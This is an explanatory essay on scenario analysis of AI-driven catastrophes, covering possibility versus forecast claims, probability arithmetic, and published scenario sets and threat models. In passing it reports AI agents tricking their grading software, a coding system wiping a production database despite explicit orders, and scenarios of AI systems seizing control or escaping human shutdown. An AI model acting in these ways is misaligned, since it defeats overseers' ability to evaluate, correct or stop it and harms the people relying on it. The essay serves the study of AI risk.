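# Scenario Analysis of AI-Driven Losses: Possible Pathways Rather Than Forecasts

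## What a scenario set claims and what a forecast claims

In scenario analysis, people describe several courses that events could take and ask what they would do in each, instead of settling on one prediction. Military planners adopted it in the mid-twentieth century, followed by oil companies and climate researchers. People who study AI risks now use it to work out how AI systems could cause serious harm. Much of the confusion about the method comes from sentences that sound alike but make very different claims.

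Take a regional power grid under the control of an AI system, and a blackout that lasts a week. An engineer might tell the grid company any of the following:

- The AI system could cause a week-long blackout.
- There is a 30% probability that the AI system will cause a week-long blackout before the end of 2030.
- The company should keep enough trained staff on shift to run the grid by hand, so that the AI system does not cause a week-long blackout.

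An engineer who says a blackout "could" happen makes a possibility claim. She means that a blackout is consistent with current knowledge, without saying how likely it is. If she gives the blackout a 30% probability and a date, she makes a forecast, a claim about what will happen or how probable it is, which can later be scored against events. Her argument about staffing is advocacy because it aims to win support for a particular action or policy.

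A person can accept one of these without accepting the others. The company's director can agree that the blackout could happen but think 30% is far too high, or he can accept the 30% and still refuse to pay for the staff. A union official can put the probability at 1% and still demand the staff, because people on home ventilators would die in a week without power. If the engineer says that the probability will rise to 40% if the company cuts its night shift, she is making a conditional forecast, which states what will follow if a given event or action occurs. Nobody can score that forecast unless the company cuts the shift.

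In safety engineering, a loss is any outcome that those affected regard as unacceptable, such as a blackout, a harmful product update or human extinction. A pathway is the chain of causes that leads from a starting condition to a loss. A scenario describes one course of events that could follow from stated conditions, and a scenario set is several of these, built together to show how widely outcomes could differ. Someone who presents a scenario set claims that each scenario is possible and that the future could vary at least this much, but not that any particular scenario will happen.

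### Where the word comes from

The term "scenario" comes from film and theatre, where it means a brief sketch of a story with just enough detail to convey plot and character. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, analysts at the RAND Corporation, the American defence research institute, adopted the term for exercises in the 1940s and 1950s in which officials had to respond to invented international crises. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who later founded the Hudson Institute, brought it into civilian use. In *The Use of Scenarios*, a chapter of their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Anthony Wiener describe a scenario as an attempt to set out "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". They write that it gives the analyst a feeling for events and for the points at which someone's choice changes their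 course, and they are explicit that the analyst does not use it to predict.

Pierre Wack brought the method to Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. *Scenario planning*, an overview on the discussion site LessWrong, repeats the claim that the method helped Shell cope with the oil shock better than its competitors did, but one company's experience of one shock is thin evidence. Arie de Geus, who headed Shell's strategic planning group, studied the method's history and found that most of its value came from the decision-making that followed the writing of the scenarios.

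Kahn and Wiener also made forecasts, but kept them separate from their scenarios. Their article in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a journal issue on the work of a commission under the sociologist Daniel Bell, lists a hundred areas in which they thought innovation "will almost certainly occur" within thirty-three years. The list includes widespread use of nuclear reactors for power and human hibernation lasting months to years. Readers in 2000 could check each item on the list, but they could not check the scenarios in the same way. Muehlhauser (2016) later checked forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Bell's commission wanted to consider multiple futures, partly because a single projection may be wrong and partly because people who fix on one picture may shut out paths they would have preferred.

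The word "scenario" has never had a settled meaning, and *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) finds scholars openly admitting their confusion about it. Probably the most useful classification is in *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006), which sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen (predictive), what can happen (explorative), or how to reach a target (normative). FoAM's *Scenario methods* lists two types in each category. Predictive scenarios are forecasts or what-if studies, explorative scenarios are external or strategic, and normative scenarios are preserving or transforming.

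The oceanographer Roger Revelle's contribution to the discussions of Bell's commission contains all three. He stated what will happen by extrapolating the rise in carbon dioxide, saying that the air would hold about 25% more of it in 2000 than in 1900. Scientists did not fully understand the causal relations that determined the effect on the climate, so he gave a range of what can happen, from a warming of a few tenths of a degree to one of three or four degrees. He also observed that people might want the climate to stay as it was, which is a target, and that they would then have to search for a route to it by inventing ways to offset the carbon dioxide.

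Börjeson and colleagues count predictive work as a type of scenario because so many practitioners do, though they admit that Kahn and Wiener would have refused to. A document with "scenario" in its title may therefore contain a forecast, and readers can tell only from the text. Most scenarios of AI losses are explorative, although *AI 2027*, a widely read month-by-month narrative published in 2025, comes close to forecasting.

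### What would show each claim to be wrong

Forecasts are the easiest to check, at least in principle. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed what has become the standard score for a yes-or-no forecast. Write 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the result. The engineer's 30% then gives

blackout: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

no blackout: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

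where 0 is a perfect score and 1 the worst possible. She does badly if the lights go out and well if they stay on. Neither result shows that 30% was the wrong number, since things with a 30% probability ought to happen three times in ten. What can discredit a forecaster is a run of forecasts. Suppose she gives 30% to a hundred different events and sixty of them occur. Her average score is 0.33, while a colleague who said 60% every time would have scored 0.24. She also gains nothing by shading her numbers. If events of some kind do occur 30% of the time, a forecaster who always says 30% can expect to average 0.21, and one who always says 10%, or always 50%, can expect 0.25.

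Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, reports a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus. That is better than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to every question. The score could reflect real skill on hard questions, or little more than knowledge of how often such questions resolve each way. If about seven in ten came out the same way, someone who knew only that and always gave that outcome a 70% chance would score 0.21.

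The losses that matter most never provide the run of forecasts needed to test a forecaster's accuracy. Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, reviews expert judgement, statistical forecasting, prediction markets and Delphi panels (repeated rounds of questions to a group of experts) and finds fundamental weaknesses in all of them when the event is rare and its impact high. Such forecasts are hard to score partly because small probabilities produce nearly identical scores when the event doesn't happen. Suppose one forecaster gives a week-long blackout a 1% probability this year and another gives it 0.1%. If no such blackout occurs, their scores, measured by squared error, are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Their forecasts differ by a factor of ten, but it would take centuries of grid operation to find out which was more accurate. If the loss is human extinction, the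 forecasts could not be scored after the event because no one would be alive to do it.

The philosopher Gregor Betz, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has tried to work out how to test claims about what is possible against evidence. His *What's the worst case?* (2010) begins with the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under certainty people know what will happen, under risk they know the probabilities, and under uncertainty they know only what is possible. Betz argues that because nobody can give reliable probabilities for many systems, including the global climate, claims about mere possibility need their own standards of proof.

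Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, takes "possible" to mean consistent with current knowledge. An analyst therefore establishes a possibility by showing that all her assumptions are consistent with each other and with existing scientific knowledge, and a critic refutes it by finding a contradiction. In the grid case, an inspector who discovers that the AI system has no connection to the circuit breakers has refuted any pathway in which it opens them. Discovering that the system has run for ten years without a fault would give him a strong reason to lower the forecast, but would not refute any pathway.

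Many developments have neither been shown to be possible nor been ruled out. Betz calls them non-falsified possibilities, and he uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2001 sea-level projections to show what happens when experts overlook them. The panel took its range for future sea-level rise entirely from climate model simulations, although scientists knew that the models did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. The top of the published range was therefore only the highest rise the models could produce. A coastal planner who took it for the worst case would have built a sea wall too low for rises that nobody had ruled out. The panel later added robust upper bounds to its model results.

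The opposite mistake is to call a development possible just because a model produced it. Betz argues that a model result shows a possibility only if the model, its parameter values and its starting conditions are jointly consistent with what scientists know. He doubts that climate, energy or macroeconomic models pass this test, because they contain simplifications known to be false. AI scenarios seem unlikely to do better, since most are prose and leave many of their assumptions unstated. A typical AI loss scenario is probably best described as not ruled out, which is a weaker claim than that it has been shown to be possible.

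Betz's "possible" does not come in degrees, but some hazard forecasters use the word for something that does, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) uses two 50:50 predictions to show why forecasters want degrees. A statistician gives those odds for the next flip of a coin after flipping it a hundred times, and a pundit gives them for a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Only the statistician has evidence for those odds. Graded possibility theory lets a forecaster record that difference by assigning values that work roughly as upper bounds on an uncertain probability. These values are similar to a forecast but more cautious, whereas a possibility claim in Betz's sense contains no number.

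The case for a preventive measure depends on how likely the loss is, how bad it would be, how well the measure works and what it costs. As an invented example, suppose a week-long blackout would cost £2 billion, and hiring extra staff for £100 million would halve its probability. If that probability is 30% without them, the staff would save £300 million on average and are worth hiring. If it is 1%, they would save £10 million on average and are not worth hiring, unless the decision-maker values something the calculation leaves out. Knowing only that a blackout is possible does not settle whether to hire them.

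Advocates of hopeful outcomes can also mistake a possible outcome for one that someone can bring about. Betz illustrates the difference with the number of sun-like stars in the galaxy, which could be even, though no one can make it so. He argues that the World Wide Fund for Nature at least came very close to this mistake in 2011, when it presented a scenario of a fully renewable energy supply by 2050 as proof that the world could achieve one. A scenario in which rival AI developers agree to slow down would invite the same criticism if its author offered it as evidence that someone can get them to agree.

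### A polycrisis that may never happen

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) is a good example of a possibility claim about AI because Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, states plainly what he is not claiming. He uses "threat model" to mean a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. His mechanism is a polycrisis, a cluster of harms that make one another worse. He compares his aim to that of NASA engineers, who look for failures plausible enough to deserve study or prevention, without trying to prove that a mission will fail.

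Bales begins with conditions that he assumes without argument. Power stays spread across many people, governments and companies. Change is fast, but slow enough for humans to keep up, at least with help from AI tools. No insatiable AI agent emerges that would conquer the world to make paperclips. AI improves rapidly and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. Everything that follows is conditional on these assumptions, although Bales allows later events to overturn them.

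The argument has three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. The second is that these harms together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the total damage will be an existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

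Bales's argument depends mainly on the claim that harms interact, with some reducing a society's ability to deal with the rest. Rising unemployment and inequality can set off unrest that weakens the state. Repeated attacks use up money and official attention, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. The rich buy protection, so they notice the harms less and do less about them. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. Bales sees three ways this could end in catastrophe. A few people, firms or countries may end up with nearly all the power. Competition may push everyone to hand decisions to AI systems until no human is in control. Or AI systems may seize control, which he thinks would be easier in a society already in disarray.

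Bales mentions effects that could offset the harms but deliberately sets most of them aside, because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. For example, AI may help those who defend computer networks more than those who attack them, and a frightening accident may push a government into regulation that prevents other harms. Leaving out such effects would be a serious fault in a forecast, because a probability has to take account of everything that bears on the outcome. Bales claims only that the path is possible, and offsetting effects can make it less likely without contradicting that claim. Readers therefore cannot infer from the paper how likely a polycrisis is, and Bales says that he has not shown it to be inevitable or even "more likely than not".

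He describes what he has shown as "sufficiently plausible", a standard that requires more than the absence of a contradiction but does not require a probability. He justifies this standard by what is at stake, so a worse outcome needs less plausibility to be worth studying. That is a sensible way to decide what to study, but it makes "plausible" partly a judgement about how bad the outcome would be, which a reader could mistake for a purely factual finding.

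A claim that something is possible also depends on what was known when it was made. Bales calls his survey of harms a snapshot and says he finished it on 15 February 2025. At the time, he judged the cyber capabilities of language models rudimentary and thought serious ones might come later. That judgement is already out of date, and the growth in these capabilities since then makes his scenario more plausible.

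### How unlikely paths add up

Go back to the grid and give the blackout a pathway with six steps. The company hands minute-by-minute control to the AI system. It cuts the night shift. An update changes how the system reads a sensor. The system disconnects lines that it should have left alone. The two people on duty fail to notice in time. Damaged equipment then stretches the restart to a week. Let each step have a probability of 0.6, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The number is invented and generous, and it makes every step more likely than not. The whole path has a probability of

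0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047

or 4.7%, less than one chance in twenty. Adding a seventh step of the same kind brings it down to 2.8%. More detail always makes a story less probable or leaves it where it was, although people in experiments often judge the detailed version likelier.

Now suppose that there are eight such pathways to the same blackout, beginning with a cyberattack, say, or a heatwave, or a badly written contract. Each has a probability of 4.7%, and no two of them can both happen. Their probabilities add:

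8 × 0.0467 ≈ 0.37

The blackout has a probability of 37%. A director who dismisses each of the eight stories as unlikely is right about each one, but he wrongly stops worrying about the blackout. A scenario set can therefore describe a serious risk even when none of its scenarios is likely. Calling a scenario improbable may be a fair comment on that scenario, but it is a poor objection to the set.

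Adding the probabilities works only if the paths exclude one another, which real ones rarely do. If the eight were independent and could occur together, the probability of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)⁸, about 32%. (Risk builds up over time in the same way. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63% over a century.) If the eight shared their first five steps and differed only in the sixth, the probability of a blackout from any of them could not exceed 0.6⁵, or 7.8%.

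The total is also extremely sensitive to the probability guessed for each step. If the guess is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the eight exclusive paths add up to 12.5%, and if it is 0.7, they add up to 94%. Few people could defend a choice between 0.5 and 0.7 for a question like whether tired staff will notice a fault. The sum is useful for showing that small probabilities can add up, but it is a poor way to estimate their total.

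Bales's three routes to catastrophe, for example, overlap and don't cover every possibility. He expects both concentrated power and the gradual loss of human control to make an AI takeover easier, so adding the routes' probabilities would count some futures twice. In a footnote, he adds that a weakened society could fall to a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that AI could help someone develop a weapon deadlier than any that now exists. Even if someone knew the probabilities of the three routes, there would be no reason for them to sum to one or any other particular figure.

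The share of scenarios that end in a given outcome is not the probability of that outcome. Betz criticizes two researchers, Krey and Clarke, for treating it as one. They examined 162 global energy scenarios and concluded that some renewable sources were more likely than others to play an important role. That conclusion would follow only if the 162 were a random sample of all possible energy futures, or covered the whole range with each one equally likely. Neither was true, since these were just the futures that modellers had happened to write down. Likewise, if seven of ten AI scenarios end in disaster, that reflects what their writers chose to describe and does not imply a 70% chance of disaster.

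### If almost anything is possible

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that almost anything is possible, so we learn almost nothing from being told that an AI disaster is possible.

Kahn and Wiener faced an early version of this complaint from critics who thought scenarios were so remote from reality that they were misleading and even dangerous. They replied that nobody can be sure what is remote from a reality that has not arrived yet, and that if a particular scenario is unrealistic, critics should attack that scenario rather than the method. The second point is good, but the first would excuse any story. They do better elsewhere in the Hudson Institute chapter, where they ask that a scenario start from a reasonable version of the present and that the people in it behave as decision-makers might be expected to.

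The sceptic is right about claims such as "An AI system might ruin the grid by means that nobody can foresee", which is nearly impossible to refute because it includes no specific steps for a critic to dispute. Betz gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. The safety group replied that no consistent physical account existed in which such black holes were stable and took in matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he points out that there might be an account that no physicist has thought of. If that objection is enough to keep a possibility open, no outcome can be ruled out, and it is pointless to call one possible.

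A claim about a pathway is much easier to evaluate. Its author states her assumptions, so a reader can reject one. She gives a causal chain, so an engineer can examine each link and ask what would have to be true for one step to cause the next. She also checks the chain against the evidence, so a single fact can refute it, as the missing connection to the circuit breakers would refute one account of the blackout. A scenario that meets these standards rules something out, as any claim should. It also shows the grid company where to look, which can be useful even if the events never happen. In a 1960s American crisis exercise about an imaginary Soviet invasion of Iran, one participant realised that ten times as much jet fuel was available locally as everybody had thought, because Iranians cooked and heated their homes with kerosene, which aircraft can burn.

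How much someone learns from a possibility claim depends a good deal on what they already believed. A director who already assumes that the AI system could black out the region learns little from the engineer's warning. If he has signed a contract on the understanding that it cannot, he learns that the contract rests on a false and potentially costly assumption.

The objection is partly right, because far more pathways pass these tests than anyone could write up, and somebody has to choose among them. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program reports that exercises usually contain between two and seven scenarios, most often three or four. It also holds that serious use of a scenario presumes the situation is likely enough to be worth busy people's attention. Anyone who picks four paths out of thousands has therefore already made a rough judgement of probability, or of probability and severity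 together. Authors who say they attached no probabilities to their scenarios usually mean that they attached no numerical ones.

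## Building scenarios from combinations of uncertain factors

Several teams have recently used morphological analysis to narrow hundreds or millions of possible AI futures to a handful. They list the uncertain factors, work out every possible combination, and discard those that make no sense. Choosing the scenarios still takes judgement, but readers can see where it was used and dispute it.

### From factors to stories

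The method has six steps:

1. Choose the uncertain factors. Each should matter a lot to the outcome and be hard to predict.
2. List the values that each factor could take, so that exactly one of them holds in any future.
3. Combine them. One value from each factor makes a combination, and every combination is a candidate scenario.
4. Compare the values two at a time and strike out each pair that cannot hold together, along with every combination that contains it.
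5. Select a few of the remaining combinations, usually ones that differ a good deal.
6. Write each of these as a causal story that leads from the present to that combination.

The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values, so it grows very quickly. Ten factors with five values each give

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

combinations. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need more than eighteen years without sleep, and an eleventh factor would raise that to ninety-three.

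Comparing pairs of values is far quicker than checking every combination. Ten factors with five values each make 45 pairs of factors, and each of those contains 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so the analyst must make 1,125 judgements. At a minute each, that takes about nineteen hours. Each pair of values appears in 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, and ruling out that pair eliminates all of them.

The number of combinations that remain depends heavily on how strict the analyst is. If she struck out a tenth of the pairs at random, about 85,000 combinations would remain on average, and if she struck out a fifth, about 425 would. Analysts don't strike out pairs at random, but a slightly stricter one could easily end up with a very different set.

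Checking pairs can also miss a contradiction among three values. Suppose the grid company can afford any two of a night shift, a backup control room and new sensors, but not all three. Each pair passes the check, although a future with all three is impossible.

Analysts with only one or two uncertain factors can skip most of this process. Convergence Analysis gives the example of the economist Korinek, who varied only when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) arrives. His scenarios were AGI in about five years, AGI in about twenty, and business as usual. The AI company Anthropic varied only how hard it will be to make AI safe, and considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. Combining the two sets gives nine futures, few enough to examine one by one.

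Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning about combinations at four to six factors. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well EU competition law would work under different AI futures, had five factors and 486 combinations, so they mostly examined each factor separately. Examining factors separately misses anything that depends on how they combine. For example, someone might generally prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but prefer five if making AI safe turns out to be easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

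### A case with twelve futures

One example uses three uncertain factors. Progress in AI can plateau, continue steadily or be fast. Either one developer leads or several do. Oversight by regulators and inspectors either lags behind the technology or keeps pace with it. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

The analyst rules out "plateau with one developer" because she thinks rivals would catch up with a leader that had stopped improving. She also rules out "fast with oversight keeping pace" because legislatures take years to pass a law. Each exclusion removes two combinations, which leaves eight.

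| Progress | Leading developers | Oversight lagging | Oversight keeping pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | One | out | out |
| Plateau | Several | in | in |
| Steady | One | in | in |
| Steady | Several | in | in |
| Fast | One | in | out |
| Fast | Several | in | out |

Neither exclusion rests on a contradiction. A developer could keep its lead during a plateau in AI progress if it owned most of the chips, and inspectors might keep up with fast progress if their AI tools were as good as the developers'. Both pairs should have been kept by Betz's standard, under which only a contradiction refutes a possibility.

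Striking out "fast with oversight keeping pace" is the more serious mistake because it removes every scenario in which oversight keeps up with fast progress. A minister who reads the finished set will see oversight lagging in both fast scenarios, and may well conclude that fast progress leads to weak oversight and that the only remedy is to slow AI down. But the analyst assumed that link when she checked for consistency, and no later step tested it. None of the eight scenarios will help the minister work out what inspectors would need to keep up with fast progress. Restoring the pair would give ten scenarios, with oversight keeping pace in five of the ten rather than three of the eight.

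### What real teams struck out

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025) presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where the team works, has published an unusually full account of how they developed the scenarios. They began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research, and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. For example, they dropped a global recession because it matters mainly by reducing developers' funding, and job losses because these depend largely on what AI systems can do.

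The nine remaining factors are yes-or-no questions, so they can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on developing the most powerful models.

The team describes four exclusions, which on their own would cut the 512 combinations to 210. One removes every combination in which the American and Chinese governments race each other while AI cannot yet speed up AI research. The team reasons that governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research would bring. This exclusion seems too strong, since governments can race towards a capability they only expect.

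The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. That choice is defensible, but it means the set is not evidence that open-weight models lead to large-scale misuse.

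The team also excluded futures with neither automated AI research nor a reliable method of alignment (getting AI systems to share their developers' goals), because it considers misalignment less dangerous when systems are less capable. Taken literally, this means the only slower futures left are those in which somebody has solved alignment, much as the twelve-combination example kept only fast futures with poor oversight. By contrast, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) states that AI systems operating outside human control could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability.

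The team grouped similar surviving combinations and picked those it considered essential for policymakers, which produced ten narratives. It had expected about ten, so as not to overwhelm readers. The five published scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

The British set also depended heavily on an expert vote late in the process. For the first version, made in 2023, officials took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. They cut these to 13 by testing each outcome against every other, and then experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The experts could have chosen any of 1,287 different sets of five from the 13.

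The June 2026 version has six uncertainties and five new scenarios. In Slow Burn, progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but security measures are less effective and AI still causes significant disruption. Progress continues in both Augmented Growth, where people still have a part in most tasks, and Transformation Economy, where they no longer do. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The officials did not estimate how likely each scenario is. They also assumed that the British government takes no action in any of them, so that departments can test policies against them. The scenarios are therefore a poor guide to what will happen if the government acts.

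In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes four scenarios for AI progress. They range from stalled to accelerated development, according to a summary that accompanies the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The work contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026. Ordering the scenarios by the pace of progress makes them easy to understand, but readers have to work out separately how well different kinds of oversight would work at the same pace.

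### Letting a survey choose

An older study, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), used a survey and a computer for much of the selection. It had 14 factors, four with four possible values and ten with three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. People who work on AI, risk and governance rated how likely each value was and how much impact it would have. The survey received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, perhaps because impact was harder to judge.

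They then worked with pairs of values instead of whole combinations, and averaged the two ratings. Human-level AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff, in which states and companies race towards it, had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. A standard clustering program sorted 1,120 such pairs into groups with similar scores, and the researchers turned these into four futures:

- Balancing Act, in which countries turn inward and AI stays weak for decades.
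- Accelerating Change, in which technology giants consolidate power faster than institutions can adapt.
- Shadow Intelligent Networks, in which general abilities emerge from many connected systems.
- Emergence, in which a state outside the West reaches superintelligence suddenly during an arms race.

The ratings are not probabilities, although the paper often gives them as percentages. Two things cannot both happen with a probability of 0.53 if one of them has a probability of 0.51. Respondents also gave 0.42 to the arrival of advanced AI within 20 years, 0.66 to 20–40 years and 0.43 to more than 40 years, which adds up to 1.51. The researchers had told them to rate each value independently, so the ratings did not have to add up to 1.

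The consistency check seems to have removed very little. The 14 factors allow only 981 pairs of values from different factors, fewer than the 1,120 that went into the clustering, though three superintelligence conditions, which the paper defines separately, may account for the difference. The researchers' only example of an inconsistent pair is a value matched with itself. Values therefore ended up in the same future because people had rated them similarly, whether or not one would lead to another. Kilian and colleagues find parts of Accelerating Change less intuitive, such as its good safety standards in a hostile geopolitical climate.

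Convergence Analysis makes the more general criticism that the four futures are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts. That seems right, although Kilian and colleagues say they wanted to map plausible futures rather than predict one.

### Writing the causal story

A combination of factors describes a state of the world but does not explain how it would come about. The Centre for Future Generations therefore wrote its scenarios year by year, with some starting the same way and diverging after an event.

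In Plateau, a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, developers run out of high-quality text to train on, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. Investors lose interest. In 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles on a training run five times larger than any previous public one. If the run disappoints, funding collapses, and people get time to adapt to small, cheap models. If it succeeds, rivals poach FrontierAI's researchers, and a company called OmniAI releases a comparable model for anyone to download, with safeguards built in. A research collective breaks the safeguards in December. Hackers adopt the uncensored versions, and ransomware hits shops, logistics networks and local governments.

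Telling that second ending as a story, rather than listing it as a combination of yes-or-no answers, gives critics specific steps to question, such as whether so many organisations would ignore OmniAI's warnings. The story also includes a moment, just before the release, when somebody could have acted.

Detailed scenarios also go out of date faster. Plateau assumes that agents keep losing track during long tasks, but the Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. The stall in the scenario already looks too early, although that figure covers one kind of work at partial reliability, and progress could still stall from this higher level.

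Some researchers start from the harm instead of combining uncertain factors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps one pathway for each of six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each pathway runs from a hazard, Chin's term for the source of harm, through an event to its consequences. In gradual loss of control, for example, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces human workers until people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

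These diagrams help analysts find where to intervene. Because people want capable AI, nobody is likely to stop the gradual pathway at its source. Chin therefore places most of the preventive measures later, in how society adopts AI and provides for those who lose their jobs. The pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. Chin observes that people who argue for that risk usually treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence and leave out the physical steps that would lead to it. For harms that arise from interactions and feedback, Chin recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines control actions instead of combining factors.

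Convergence Analysis proposes combining the two approaches by generating scenarios from factors, then judging each strategy in each scenario against both threat models like Bales's and theories of victory, which describe ways to avoid an existential catastrophe. It suggests that theories of victory may prove more useful, because designing a strategy to reach one outcome is easier than designing one to avoid many. Researchers have written far less about theories of victory than about threat models.

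### How many published scenarios are concrete

It makes sense to review existing scenarios of lost control before inventing new ones. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and applied three filters.

A passage counted as a scenario if it gave a detailed account of the events leading to an outcome, or a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause it. It counted as loss of control if it fitted any of four official or consensus definitions, one of which is that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This left 40 scenarios. Only 12 of these had outcomes concrete enough for the team to estimate their economic cost.

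Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Of the other eight, two involve engineered pandemics, two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each involves war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The estimated costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

The team sorted these outcomes into three degrees. "Deviation" covers harms that are easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from an American national risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can eventually contain it, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and the other four were strict.

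Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" should not cover deviations. That may be a sensible use of the term, but small losses still happen. Their paper mentions a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. People who write about the future of AI have little reason to cover an accident of that size, so the absence of such accidents from the literature reflects these writers' interests more than what could go wrong.

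The requirement to price each scenario also affects the counts. Extinction is easy to price, as the team acknowledges, and this may have helped those four scenarios pass. The team left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the 12 could not include one of the outcomes that worried Bales, in which people slowly hand over their decisions to AI systems.

### Bad factors, missing combinations and shared blind spots

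An analyst who combines two uncertainties into one factor leaves out every future in which the two turn out differently. The first set of British scenarios treated the spread of AI use and its effect on jobs as parts of one uncertainty. Officials separated them for the 2026 version after comments from peer reviewers. In the Augmented Growth scenario, many people use AI and relatively few lose their jobs, which is hard to express on a single scale.

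The new version still has a problem of this kind because its "security" factor covers both whether AI acts as intended and how well criminals can exploit it. A system that does whatever a criminal asks would score well on the first and badly on the second. The Centre for Future Generations treats these as separate factors.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* charts its scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop, but Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both. Every scenario therefore falls on a diagonal line, and the chart has no place for a catastrophe that is over in an hour or a minor harm that nobody can ever stop.

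Combinations can go missing even when the factors are good. The Centre's team ruled out a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China unless there is a treaty. Its list of factors defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow American lead as one of less than a year. On those definitions both can be true only if the front-runner is not American. The exclusion therefore removes any future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone else and there is no treaty, which is surely one that American and European officials would want to examine. (The team words the definition differently when it explains the exclusion, so it may not have intended this.)

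Chin's six pathways also have a gap. One of Chin's dimensions separates harm from an AI system succeeding at something people don't want from harm from its failing at something they do. None of the six risks is specific to failure, as in the grid company's blackout, where the AI system misreads a sensor. Yet Kilian and colleagues' respondents rated failures the most likely dominant risk, at 0.74, ahead of misuse at 0.62. Chin says that the six are not exhaustive and were chosen partly because people often discuss them, but choosing risks this way can mean that neglected ones continue to be overlooked.

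Outside experts can catch some of these mistakes. The Centre's team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers persuaded it to add a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff. But reviewers are less likely to notice an omission if they share the authors' background. To keep its group of 20 experts independent of commercial interests, the Centre excluded people with direct industry affiliations, which also ruled out some of the people who know most about how developers work.

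Some people also worked on more than one of these scenario sets. The Centre's reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, and the Centre used that project's projections as an upper limit for most of its yearly estimates of computing power. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, the first two names on the OECD paper, contributed to the Centre's set. People in a small field are right to read one another's drafts, but the overlap means that when the Centre and the OECD both describe a range from stalled to very fast progress, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected groups.

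## Deriving loss scenarios from control actions and feedback

An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method Chin recommends, starts with the people and machines meant to keep something within safe limits, then asks how each of their actions could lead to a loss.

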